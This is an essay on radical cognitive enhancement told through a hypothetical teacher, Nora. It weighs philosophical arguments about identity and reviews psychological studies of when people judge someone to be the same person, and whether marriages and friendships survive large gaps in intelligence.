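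The seriousness of the risk is hard to judge. The Notre Dame reviewer calls this part of the argument speculative psychology with little evidence behind it, and suggests that enhancement might just as well strengthen the links between memories. A person can also see that something was small and still care about it. A woman of sixty, for example, may remember the dog she had at seven more fondly than a contract she signed last month.

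### Growing up a second time

Children go through enormous changes, and few adults regret having grown up. Bostrom makes this point against Glannon and argues that if a child keeps her identity as she becomes an adult, an adult could presumably keep hers as she becomes posthuman. If the standard for keeping one's identity is so strict that the adult would lose hers, then the child loses hers too, and is no worse off for it. Bostrom adds that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune.

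Agar admits there is something "a bit tragic" about growing up, because children lose interests they loved. He thinks it is worth doing once, because it leads to adulthood, when a person has the mental and emotional resources to make final plans for her life. A child's plans don't have the same authority. Responsible parents won't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however well he argues for it, because his adult self will be a better judge.

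If Nora expected to become posthuman, she would be like a child again. She would have to treat her marriage and her teaching as provisional, because she couldn't predict what her later self would value. Unlike a child, she would have no posthuman parents to stop her from making plans that her later self would regret. Whatever made step 3 attractive might make step 4 attractive too, so her commitments could remain provisional for centuries.

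Danaher (2014), in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*, finds Agar's arguments unpersuasive. He says Agar comes close to defining adulthood as the stage after which no further change in a person's values is desirable, which would make Agar's conclusion true by definition. He also doubts that one period of a person's life should have authority over another. Those being enhanced would have no parents to guide them, but he suggests that the first person to become posthuman could guide the next.

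Agar replies that an adult's authority comes from her capacity for rational choice, even if she sometimes chooses badly. He also points out that most children want to grow up because they are excited to do what their parents do. Adults who don't expect to become posthuman have no such reason to defer to a cleverer version of themselves, and can reject that version's opinion of their marriages.

This answer works well for an adult who does not want to change, but less well for Nora if the offer tempts her, because she would then resemble the children who look forward to growing up. And if adults are able to make final plans for their lives, it is unclear why becoming posthuman could not be one of them.

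But Bostrom's comparison is weaker than it seems. Adults judge childhood by adult standards, much as pod people judge human life by theirs. A stronger reason to grow up is that the alternative is poor. If a boy took what Agar calls a Peter Pan pill, which would stop his mind from maturing, all his friends would outgrow him. A child also has few commitments that growing up would break, whereas Nora, whose life is already under way, has many.

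Davies answers the worry about endless upgrades by imagining an infinitely long beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. Anyone who always walks on will never enjoy it, but most people would eventually put down their towels, knowing that the spot was somewhat arbitrary. He thinks a life needs a settled period, but not necessarily at the current level of adult human intelligence. Nora could therefore plan to stop at step 2, though the woman who arrived there might want to continue.

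### Is the reluctance only a bias?

People often prefer what they already have simply because they have it. In one study of Californian electricity customers, 60% of those with a reliable supply chose to keep it, and only 6% chose a cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers who already had that less reliable service, 58% chose to keep it, and only 6% chose the reliable one. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much of the opposition to raising human intelligence comes from the same bias.

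Their test is to ask anyone who opposes a small rise in intelligence whether a small fall would be better. Almost everyone will say no, as Nora would if someone suggested that she eat lead paint. If *V*(*x*) is how good things would be at intelligence *x*, a person who objects to a small change *d* in either direction believes that the present level, *x*₀, is a local optimum:

$$V(x_0-d)<V(x_0)>V(x_0+d)$$

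Usually only a few points on a curve are higher than the points on either side, so it would be a surprising coincidence if our present intelligence were at one of them. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people who reject both raising and lowering intelligence should explain why, and that we should suspect bias if they can't.

Bostrom and Ord consider several possible reasons for keeping human intelligence at its present level. Evolution may have found the best level, as it probably did for the size of the heart relative to the body. But our ancestors on the savannah didn't need to read, and natural selection favours reproduction rather than happiness. The change might also have unforeseen effects, though these could be good as well as bad. Bostrom and Ord imagine a group of *Australopithecus*, an ancient relative of modern humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are, when they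 could hardly have foreseen benefits such as poetry.

People might also object that changing would be disruptive, or fear that it would turn them into somebody else. Bostrom and Ord answer with a story in which a chemical in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and everyone has gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to cancel it. Years later the chemical disappears, and people will gradually become more intelligent than before unless they put it back. Putting it back would be absurd, which suggests that gaining the same amount of intelligence would also be good if the water had never been contaminated.

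The story supports step 1, but the test is less conclusive for larger changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Bostrom and Ord concede this in a footnote. Nora's life might, for example, improve up to step 2 and get worse after it. Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof.

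The test also has less force when people choose for themselves. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received a mug or a large chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had. They accept that this may not be an error, because the students may have grown fond of their gifts. They say that someone making an ethical judgement must look beyond personal likings, but Nora is deciding about her own life, and her attachments are part of what she stands to lose. Similarly, she wouldn't exchange her sister for a duller or wittier one, even if she didn't think her sister had exactly the right amount of wit.

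The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a preference of this kind. He thought we have a reason to keep a beautiful statue even if we could destroy it and make a better one. Davies thinks the idea is especially convincing for relationships, where people value a particular person and a shared history. But he says large enough benefits can outweigh the preference, and a radical enhancement might offer them.

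### Would smaller steps answer Agar?

Danaher suggests that Nora could become posthuman through many small changes, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Agar replies that gradual dementia is still worth preventing. That is true, but dementia is bad at every stage, whereas Nora might welcome each upgrade. Davies has a better example, in which a young couple in love go into politics and slowly drift apart, until they stay married only for the voters. They don't regret the change and see their early love as naive, but if they had foreseen it at the start, they would have had good reason to resist it.

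Small steps might still help Nora's marriage because, as Davies points out, a couple who change gradually can influence each other's development.

In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) would spread the steps over many generations. Each generation would receive a moderate enhancement, which would become normal before the next one came. After enough generations, people would be far beyond any human alive today, although nobody would have gone through a radical change. To avoid radical change, each new enhancement must have only moderate effects compared with the recipient's own baseline, which doctors would measure at age two or later. Some enhancements would therefore have to come before birth or in early childhood.

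This avoids much of Agar's objection, but only by enhancing different people. Nora's distant descendants might be posthuman without having given up anything they loved, but she could have only a moderate improvement. Even step 2 might be too much for her under Brennan's rule, because it would raise an ordinary teacher to the level of the most able people alive. Agar would probably count step 2 as moderate, since he compares it with what humans in general can do.

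### Wanting a future that one can't imagine

Pomona College's teaching notes give two conditions that the philosopher Bernard Williams set for wanting to live for ever. The person who lives on must clearly be me, and my future life must be suitably related to the desires that make me want to go on living now. Williams called these desires categorical. We have other desires only on the assumption that we will be alive anyway, according to an essay from IEET. Nora wants lunch, but that isn't her reason for living, whereas finishing her book might be.

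Williams thought that immortality would eventually exhaust anyone's categorical desires, the ones that give a person a reason to go on living. In an opera he discusses, a woman has been 42 for three centuries and is tired of herself. She can escape boredom only if her character changes enough, but then her new life may have too little to do with what she wanted to live for.

For Nora, the answer depends largely on her categorical desires. Step 2 would probably help her finish her book. If she also wants to know why some children never learn to read, step 3 might serve that desire better than anything else. If she mainly wants to grow old with her husband, more intelligence might not help at all.

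The philosopher L. A. Paul raises the further problem that some choices change the person who makes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a transformative experience teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and changes their core preferences. In *The Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014), she imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it and say that it is amazing. But they are vampires now, so their enthusiasm may only show that people like being vampires once they have become one. As the Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021) puts it, you have to decide whether to go by your present preferences or the ones you would have afterwards.

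People face this problem in ordinary life, for example when they decide whether to have a child, and it would be strange to call every such decision irrational. But the problem limits the reasons Nora can give. Before choosing step 2, she can talk to brilliant people about their lives, though none of them became brilliant overnight. She has nobody to ask about step 3, and even if somebody had taken it, their answer might be like a vampire's.

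### Would she lose her dignity?

The bioethicist Leon Kass objects to such changes even if the people who make them are happy. He thinks turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and trying to turn him into more than a man might be too. He predicts that people who gained complete technical control over their own nature would end up like "a contented cow", without love or longing.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies that nature has also given us cancer and dementia, and that human nature includes a capacity for torture and genocide, so something isn't worth keeping merely because it is natural. Kass cites the novel *Brave New World*, but the rulers in that novel stunted most of the characters' minds, whereas Nora is offered the opposite. Bostrom accepts that some changes would be degrading, perhaps including one that made Nora placid, but he doesn't think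 degradation is inevitable.

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama is more concerned about equality. He believes that all humans share an essential quality, which he calls Factor X, that entitles them all to a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He fears that giving up this idea would endanger democracy. Bostrom answers that dignity can mean either the right to basic respect or a kind of excellence, and that posthumans could have both. Western societies have extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and he sees no reason why including posthumans should lower anyone else's status.

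This is reassuring about Nora's dignity, but less so about her husband's. Agar argues that radical cognitive enhancement would probably create beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people. If a fire trapped one of each and rescuers could save only one, they might have to save the enhanced one, as we would save a person before a cat. The Notre Dame reviewer replies that beings with better moral judgement might decide that even animals deserve better treatment than we give them. Either way, the unenhanced are the ones threatened, and Nora might refuse step 3 for their sake.

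### Nora's choice

It could make sense for Nora to accept step 2. Agar has no objection in principle, and she could meet most of Bostrom's seven conditions by going slowly and keeping the right to stop. Her tastes would probably change, as they did when she went to university. But she could refuse without being biased if she likes her life and has no particular use for the extra ability.

Step 3 is much harder to justify for someone like her. The conditions about desires and relationships matter most to her, and nobody could promise that she would meet them. She would be risking a marriage and a career she values for a life she can't picture, and the only judge of the result would be the woman she became, whose standards she can't examine beforehand. A mathematician with no close ties, who had spent thirty years on one problem and wanted above all to know the answer, might reasonably take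 the step.

Danaher points out that the alternative matters too. If Nora were dying and step 3 were the only cure, even a small chance of keeping some of what she loves would be better than none. Agar agrees that it can be sensible to accept one risk of death to avoid a greater one, just as it makes sense to jump from a car speeding towards a cliff. He would still rather survive as a moderately enhanced human if that were possible.

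## What makes others say that someone is no longer the same person?

Whichever step Nora chose, her husband and sister would judge whether she was still Nora by how she behaved rather than by a theory of identity. Psychologists have studied which changes lead people to say that someone is no longer the same person.

The classic case is Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old American railway worker who survived an iron bar shooting through his skull in 1848 and destroying part of his brain. The story goes that he became so impulsive and foul-tempered that people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Historians dispute the details. Even if the story is accurate, we don't know whether his friends were reacting to the size of the change, the damage to his moral character, or simply the fact that he had changed for the worse. The difference matters to Nora because step 2 would be a large change, but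 it need not damage her moral character or be a change for the worse.

### Kindness counts for more than memory

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with American participants. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has damaged brain tissue replaced after a car accident in 2049. In the story's five versions, Jim either thinks and acts as before or has lost his desires, his memories, his moral conscience or his ability to recognise objects. Readers then rated how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral.

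The average was 2.3 for the unchanged Jim and 2.7 for the Jim who couldn't recognise objects, a difference small enough to be chance. It was 3.7 when Jim lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience, the only version in which the average reader leaned towards saying he was no longer Jim. Losing the ability to recognise objects is a large mental change, so people can't be responding only to the size of the change.

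In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently remove one trait, and rated how much a person would change, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits averaged 61%, other personality traits 52%, and desires, memories and perception about 40% each. But losing cherished memories of time with parents scored 53%, while losing memories of commuting to work scored 22%. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, compared with 19% for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter mainly because of the relationships they belong to.

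Two experiments used supernatural stories, in which a soul moves to a new body or a dead person is reincarnated. For the reincarnation story, 118 people chose from pairs of traits the one more likely to survive. They chose honesty 89% of the time and intelligence 38%. Participants who didn't believe in souls or reincarnation answered much like those who did.

The last experiment is the most useful for Nora, because it included gains in ability. Seventy-nine people imagined meeting an old friend whom they had last seen 40 years earlier, when he was 25. They rated how much each of 56 changes would alter his "true self". Some of the averages were:

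| Change in the old friend | Change to his true self |
|---|---|
| Has become cruel | 70.6% |
| Has become tender-hearted | 58.0% |
| Is better at planning ahead | 39.2% |
| Remembers experiences more vividly | 38.1% |
| Is better at multitasking | 32.2% |
| Needs prescription glasses | 30.5% |

Presumably nobody thinks that wearing glasses makes someone a third different as a person, so the scores for planning and multitasking probably don't mean much either. Moral changes averaged 62%, while changes in basic thinking skills averaged 38%. That 24-point gap is about one standard deviation of the participants' individual gaps. If those gaps follow a bell curve, about five in six participants thought the moral changes altered the person more.

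These participants also judged that becoming a better person alters the true self. The six clearly good moral changes on the list average 59%, and the seven clearly bad ones 65%. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of related research, reports that moral change in either direction disrupts judged identity more than memory loss does. If the operation made Nora a much better person, her family might find that harder to get used to than her mathematics. The same summary reports that people with more psychopathic traits place less emphasis on morality in these judgments, and sometimes none.

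The basic finding seems fairly well supported. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* describes a growing body of evidence for it, and researchers have found the same pattern in children aged eight to ten.

### When a husband seems like a stranger

People may answer differently about an imaginary accountant and about someone they have lived with for decades. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) therefore recruited 248 people from online support groups for the families and friends of patients with one of three degenerative diseases. About three-quarters described a spouse or partner. On average, the participants had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier.

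Seventy-six of the patients had frontotemporal dementia, whose behavioural form can make people dishonest, tactless and indifferent to the suffering of others. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, best known for its effect on memory. The remaining 58 served as a comparison because they had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys muscle control.

Participants rated the patient's symptoms and said how much he or she had changed on 64 traits. Strohminger and Nichols then compared the 15 traits most closely related to morality, such as honesty and loyalty, with the 15 least related to it, such as humour, energy and intelligence. They measured judged identity with four questions, two of which appear here with a question about daily life:

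| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How much has the illness impaired daily functioning? (5 = most) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, but they differed on the four identity questions combined. A man with ALS, for example, may need help to eat and still seem like the same person to his wife. Frontotemporal dementia differed from ALS by 1.54 standard deviations, a very large effect. Alzheimer's differed from ALS by 1.05, and frontotemporal dementia from Alzheimer's by 0.45.

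Strohminger and Nichols also estimated the separate contribution of each kind of change. Moral change had a coefficient of 0.73, meaning that one standard deviation more moral change was associated with 0.73 standard deviations more judged identity change, other things being equal. Loss of language had a coefficient of 0.15. Memory loss, depression and the duration of the illness had no measurable effect. The 15 non-moral traits, which included intelligence, also had no measurable effect when taken together.

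The result for memory is less clear among the Alzheimer's patients alone. In this group, the coefficient was 0.52 for moral change and 0.28 for memory loss. The memory result could be due to chance, but a sample of 114 could easily miss a moderate effect, so it would be rash to conclude that memory loss doesn't matter to families.

The survey also found that moral change in a patient went with a worse relationship, and the statistics suggest this was almost entirely because the patient no longer seemed the same person. The results were weaker for the reverse order, in which the relationship sours first and the patient then starts to seem like a stranger. But each participant supplied all the ratings for one patient at one time, so a wife who already felt she was living with a stranger may have rated her husband as less honest and less loyal for that reason.

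### Change for the better

Gage and the patients got worse, whereas Nora would hope to get better. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) tested whether the direction of change matters. Each of 140 participants read one of two stories. In one, a kind Phineas has the accident and comes to enjoy harming people. In the other, a cruel Phineas has the accident and comes to enjoy helping them. Two characters then disagree about the result. Art thinks one man has changed, while Bart thinks the original man no longer exists and the man after the accident is somebody else.

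On a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart), the average was 2.61 when Phineas improved and 3.26 when he deteriorated. The difference, 0.36 standard deviations, is fairly small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the deterioration story would give a higher score than a random reader of the improvement story only about 60% of the time. Both averages are on Art's side of the midpoint, so most readers apparently thought that even the cruel Phineas was still Phineas, though they were less sure.

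Tobia found a similar difference with one of Parfit's examples. A young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke it. In Tobia's reversed version, the young man opposes socialism and later wants to give the land away. Readers were more inclined to say that the generous older man was still the same person and could release his wife from her promise. The averages were 2.85 and 3.63, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations.

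*Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, a later paper by Tobia, adds a case about medical data. John has given personal data to a laboratory, and only he may have it destroyed. Brain surgery then turns him from kind to cruel, or from cruel to kind, and he asks the laboratory to destroy the data. Participants were 0.52 standard deviations more willing to accept that the man was John and could make this request when he had become kind than when he had become cruel.

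These were all changes in how good someone was, rather than how clever. For a change in intelligence, Tobia turns to the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, exceptionally intelligent for a time. Some readers see the brilliant Charlie as the real Charlie, set free, and his decline as a kind of death, though the gain and the loss are about the same size and he ends much as he began. Tobia admits that the example is complicated, because the brilliant Charlie is also crueller and more selfish. If moral traits matter as much as Strohminger and Nichols found, his old workmates might reasonably be less sure than those readers that he is the same man.

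This seems encouraging for augmentation, which is meant to improve people. But Tobia warns that people who feel an enhanced person would still be the same should ask whether they feel this only because they approve of the change. If someone's survival doesn't depend on whether a change is for better or worse, these feelings are poor evidence about survival. For example, people might be less suspicious of an operation that replaced Nora with a nicer woman than of one that left her alive but bad-tempered.

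People also disagree about what counts as an improvement. A socialist and an opponent of socialism would presumably give different answers about the Russian, and Nora's old and new friends might disagree about her.

Nora differs from the people in these stories because she would have chosen the change. In the Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”*, the commentator Jennifer Rowe suggests that people might more readily accept Gage as the same person if he consciously embraced his new character. That seems likely, though a husband who had begged Nora not to have the operation might take her enthusiasm as further proof that she was no longer the same person.

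### What people think of enhancement

*Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration.

Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) reports how people ranked 19 traits by how fundamental they are. People ranked reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental, followed by wakefulness and the ability to learn languages and mathematics. They ranked empathy and kindness as the most fundamental. So the traits people would least like to alter by pill are also the ones whose loss makes someone seem a different person. Step 2 would mostly raise abilities near the bottom of this ranking,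 although creativity, which a great mathematician also needs, ranks higher.

People's reluctance to change fundamental traits also depends on how the change is described. When advertisements presented a drug as enabling the user's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, participants became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. Nora's family might likewise react very differently to "this will let her be the scholar she always was" and "this will make her cleverer than any of you".

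Riis and colleagues asked people about changing themselves, whereas *Human or Robot?* (Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary, 2019) looked at how people see others who use products to boost their mental abilities. Participants tended to dehumanise those who went beyond normal levels, seeing them as short of emotion and rather like robots, but didn't do this to people who used the same products to restore lost abilities. An identical device might therefore earn sympathy for a woman recovering from a stroke but make Nora seem cold if she used it to exceed normal levels.

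This need not contradict the idea that people are relaxed about improvement, because the two sets of results concern different judgements. Tobia asked whether someone was the same person after becoming kinder or crueller, while Castelo and colleagues asked how human someone seemed after becoming more capable. Nora's husband could be sure that she was his wife and still find her robotic.

The two judgements may also affect each other. Someone who seems to have little emotion probably also seems to have little compassion, and compassion is one of the traits people use to judge whether someone is still the same person. If so, Nora could become less recognisable without becoming less kind, because people would assume that her kindness had gone.

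People may also admire someone who has been augmented. In *Served by a cyborg*, Hess, Mende and colleagues studied how customers respond to employees whose technology takes them beyond natural human limits. They considered whether customers see these employees as more or less than human, and how warm and competent they seem. A customer has little to go on except the technology, but Nora's sister has known her all her life, so she should be harder to mislead into seeing Nora as more or less than human.

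### Would Nora's family still see her?

These findings suggest that Nora's husband and sister might well accept her as herself at step 2 if she stayed kind and loyal. People don't consider the abilities she would gain very important to who somebody is, and she could gain them without changing the traits that matter more.

One reason for caution is that participants in most of the experiments read only a few sentences about a fictional person. They read that Phineas was kind, whereas Nora's husband would have to judge her kindness from what she did. If she answered his questions before he had finished asking them, he might take it for contempt. If she quietly stopped her sister's café from opening, she might be acting out of love, but her sister would probably call it a betrayal. By step 3 her reasons might be too complicated to explain, so she could remain as kind as before without anyone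 around her being able to tell.

The survey of families asked about real people rather than imaginary ones, but the changes it covered were mostly losses. Losing an ability and gaining one can affect other people quite differently. A man who loses his sense of smell is much the same company at dinner, but if he could suddenly smell which guests were ill, frightened or pregnant, they might not want him there. The old-friend experiment did include gains, but getting better at multitasking is a much smaller change than becoming as able as the best living mathematicians.

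Researchers also disagree about what participants mean when they say that somebody is not the same person. According to *The Moral Self and Moral Duties*, Starmans and Bloom argued in 2018 that this research confuses identity with similarity. Someone who says that Jim isn't Jim any more may only mean that he is very unlike his old self. Tobia similarly suggests that such remarks may be exaggerations, like "I am not myself today". His experiments are less open to the objection, because Bart says plainly that the original man no longer exists, and the average participant sided with Art. For Nora's family the distinction may not matter much, because a sister who finds her unrecognisable has lost something whether or not she believes that Nora is literally dead.

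The experiments are good evidence about recognisability but hardly any evidence about numerical identity, meaning whether someone is literally the same individual. An exact duplicate of Nora would pass every one of these tests without being her. Nora herself might fail them all if she woke up cruel, though she would still be Nora.

Nora might also see herself differently from how others see her. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that losing all your memories could feel far more disorienting to you than it looks to your friends, and that you may see your tastes and desires as more central to who you are than your friends do. They also think competence may count for more when people judge themselves. So Nora could wake up at step 2 feeling that the woman who used to struggle with her marking was gone, while her husband noticed only that she no longer needed a shopping list.

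## Can close relationships survive a large gap in intelligence?

Nora's husband might be certain that she was still his wife and yet have nothing to say to her. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes friends as people who want what is good for each other, for the other's own sake, and who want to spend their days together. These two wishes conflict if one friend has the chance to become a god, because nobody is friends with a god and taking the chance would end the friendship.

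Aristotle thinks friends can differ a good deal in virtue, wealth or power, though he admits that nobody can say exactly how large a difference a friendship can survive. A god is much too far above humans to be their friend, and even a king is too far above most of his subjects for them to expect his friendship. He concludes that we should wish a friend only human goods, and perhaps not all of those, because everybody wants good things most of all for himself.

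Walker used the puzzle to ask whether the friend would survive the change. Even if he did, the friend who stayed human would have his own problem. Nora's husband is in that position. If he begged her to refuse step 3 because he would miss her, he would be pleading partly for his own sake, which Aristotle seems to regard as normal.

For Aristotle, a gap in virtue matters most. He says some friends love each other for their usefulness, some for pleasure and some for good character. Useful friends part when the usefulness ends, and young people who are friends for pleasure drift apart as their pleasures change, but good people who are alike in virtue stay friends for as long as they stay good. More intelligence would change Nora's usefulness and probably her pleasures, but not necessarily her virtue, so on this account the best kind of friendship could survive step 2.

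Aristotle says that the thinking part of a man seems to be the man himself, more than any other part. If he is right, an operation on Nora's intelligence would change the part of her that is most herself. Most people today would probably disagree with him, since they regard kindness as more essential to who someone is.

### What closeness depends on

A close relationship may involve shared activities, mutual understanding, dependence on each other, equal standing and affection. Few relationships have all of these in full, and a gap in intelligence would not damage all of them at the same time. At step 1, Nora would finish her marking sooner and have more time for her husband, so their marriage might even improve.

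At step 2, shared activities would probably suffer first. Aristotle thought that living together was the most characteristic thing friends do, and that people can't do it unless they enjoy the same things. If Nora and her husband do the crossword together on Sundays, she would now finish it before he could contribute. They could still cook, go for walks and complain about the neighbours, because these don't require equal ability. A couple whose main pleasure was arguing about ideas would have more to lose.

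At about the same time, Nora's husband would come to depend on her more than she depends on him. He used to be the one who understood the mortgage, and now she understands it better than the bank's staff do. She may still need someone who is pleased when she comes home, but he has fewer chances to help her, and people mind not being needed. Aristotle thought that benefactors love the people they have helped more than those people love them, much as poets love their own poems. If he was right, Nora might go on loving her husband while his love for her faded as she kept helping him.

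The gap would also strain their equal standing. When Nora and her husband disagree about money now, each has a reasonable chance of being right. If she were right nineteen times out of twenty, he would be foolish to insist, but always giving way would humiliate him. They could protect his say by each making the decisions that mainly affect their own life. Doctors similarly let patients refuse operations, even though the doctors know far more about medicine.

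Mutual understanding might last longer. At step 2, Nora couldn't explain her mathematics to her husband, but mathematicians' spouses already live with that, and he would still know why she was cross. At step 3, she would mostly understand him without his understanding her. She could follow everything he said, and often guess it beforehand, while much of what pleased or worried her would mean nothing to him. He could still put an arm round her when she was upset, but he couldn't talk through what was wrong.

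Affection might survive longest because it needs the least from the other person. Aristotle gives the example of mothers who let others bring up their children. They go on loving the children and seem content to see them do well, even if the children don't know them and give nothing back. He concludes that friendship consists more in loving than in being loved, and that loving is the main way unequal people can be friends.

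But he also distinguishes friendship from goodwill, which people can feel towards athletes they have never met. At step 4, goodwill may be the most that Nora's husband could hope for from her. A person can be fond of the ants in the garden, but seldom of one ant in particular, and the ants are unaware of the fondness.

### Love across a gap

Some of the strongest human bonds already cross a very large gap in intelligence. New parents can't discuss anything with their baby, who depends on them completely, yet many would die for their child. Part of the explanation may be that the baby will catch up. Parents talk to babies as if they already understood, and children learn to understand within a few years.

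That explanation doesn't fit adults with severe cognitive disabilities, whose carers don't expect them to catch up. The philosopher Eva Kittay has written about her daughter Sesha, who can't speak and needs help with nearly everything, but delights in music and the people she loves. In families like this, affection is mutual even without equal ability or conversation about ideas.

Nora's husband might not want love of this kind. A baby has never known any other kind, but he would remember decades as her equal. He would have lost no abilities, yet his wife would now choose simple words for him and sometimes let him win an argument. A man might accept that from a nurse after a stroke but hate it from his wife. He might even prefer a divorce. But some people are happily married to much cleverer partners, and he might be proud of her.

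Nora's sister might mind less. Adult sisters needn't live together or enjoy the same things, and many were never equals, because one was a few years older. They can meet a few times a year, talk about their mother and still feel close. Their relationship depends more on their shared past than on how much time they spend together now, so step 2 would disturb it less. It would be in greater danger if Nora stopped caring about the past, which Agar fears could happen after a radical change.

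### Leaders who are too clever for their groups

Nobody has studied a marriage with a gap like the one at step 3, because none exists. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton did propose in 1985 that a leader can be too intelligent for a group. Its members may not understand her solutions or her vocabulary, and may find her too cerebral to be one of them.

In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) explain and test the model. It assumes that intelligence in the group follows a bell curve, and that people can understand someone up to about one standard deviation above themselves, or 16 points on the IQ scale Simonton used. If *x* is the leader's intelligence in standard deviations above the group's average, and Φ(*x*) is the share of the group that scores below her, then Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1) is the share that scores below her but can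 still understand her. This share is largest at *x* = 0.5, an IQ of 108 in a group that averages 100.

A leader also has to worry about cleverer rivals, who make up 1 − Φ(*x*) of the group. Subtracting them gives a measure of her influence:

$$I(x)=\big[\Phi(x)-\Phi(x-1)\big]-\big[1-\Phi(x)\big]$$

This is highest at *x* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is an IQ of 119. On these assumptions, a leader with that IQ can get through to about 31% of the group. Nora at step 2, three standard deviations above average, could get through to about 2%.

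Antonakis and colleagues collected ratings of 379 middle managers from 2,905 subordinates, colleagues and bosses. They had complete data for 171 of the managers, who had taken a 12-minute intelligence test and averaged an IQ of about 111. Because they estimated the average IQ in the managers' groups at about 106, they expected managers with an IQ of about 124 to get the best ratings. Ratings peaked at about 120, close enough that the difference could be due to chance. They rose steeply with intelligence around an IQ of 106, levelled off at 120 and then fell.

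The curve appeared in eight of the ten kinds of effective leadership in the study, counting one borderline result. Antonakis and colleagues had expected the least and most intelligent managers to score highest on ineffective kinds of leadership, such as avoiding decisions, but they didn't find that pattern. The effect was modest. On average, allowing for the curve explained about 3% more of the variation in ratings. Agreeableness was a much stronger predictor than the researchers had expected.

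Leaders with lower ratings are not necessarily worse leaders. Antonakis and colleagues cite a correlation of .55 between the estimated intelligence of American presidents and historians' ratings of their performance, yet the brightest presidents tended to win election by the narrowest margins. Nora's husband might likewise find her harder to live with even when her advice to him was better.

The study provides almost no direct evidence about Nora's position. Only one manager scored above about 144, so step 2 is at the edge of the data and steps 3 and 4 are far beyond it. A marriage also differs from an office because the cleverer rivals in the model have no obvious counterpart at home, and Nora needs to make herself understood only to her husband and has more time to do it.

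The limit of one standard deviation looks too strict for couples. Two people picked at random would differ by more than that nearly half the time. Spouses tend to be more alike, but even if their scores correlated at .40 (an assumed figure), more than a third of couples would exceed the limit, and presumably at least some of them understand each other.

Other parts of the theory are more relevant to marriage. The ideal gap is smaller, about half a standard deviation, when a group's needs are emotional rather than practical, and a marriage is presumably among the most emotional groups. The model also assumes that a very intelligent leader can't solve the problem by simplifying what she says, because less intelligent people would find it condescending, as a spouse might.

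In Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*, Charlie and his teacher, Alice, experience a gap in intelligence from both sides. Before his operation, he is fond of her and she is patient with him. They fall in love as he catches up with her. Then he overtakes her, and remarks that with an IQ of 185 he is as far from her as he was at 70. Although the two gaps seem about the same size, Charlie finds it harder to be patient with anyone than Alice did when he was her pupil.

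Reactor's *The Rat Race* (2024) describes a scene in which Charlie learns that the scientists who treated him haven't read a new theory in a journal that hasn't been translated into English. He calls them frauds, treating them with the same contempt others once showed him. Nora's family might want to know how patient she would be after the operation, as well as how intelligent.

### Who would keep Nora's story?

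Nora could lose part of herself if she loses the people who know her. The philosophers Marya Schechtman and Hilde Lindemann both argue that other people help sustain a person's identity, though they mean rather different things by this.

Schechtman holds that a person continues over time by living a single life of the kind that persons lead, with bodily, mental and social sides. Parents name a baby and make plans for it long before it can plan for itself. Relatives go on celebrating a man's birthday and paying his bills after dementia has made him forget both. Treating a human being in this way helps to make the baby, the adult and the patient stages of one person's life, even when the mental links between them are weak. The same treatment doesn't make a doll a person.

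Lindemann is more concerned with who someone is than with whether they still exist. She thinks an identity consists largely of stories, many of which other people tell and act on. If a woman plays her forgetful husband the records he used to love and reminds the nurses that he hates being called Bob, she is, in Lindemann's term, "holding" him in an identity he can't maintain alone. People can also hold each other badly, as when parents keep treating a grown-up daughter as the baby of the family. They then need to let go of the old stories.

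If Nora's husband could no longer follow her life, Schechtman's view would hardly imply that she had ceased to exist. Nora would still have her body, her name and her place at her sister's table, and how society as a whole treats her matters more than her husband's bewilderment. The answer is less clear at step 4. If she no longer had a body that anyone could meet, and nobody knew how to treat her as a wife, a neighbour or a citizen, she might not be leading a person's life in Schechtman's sense.

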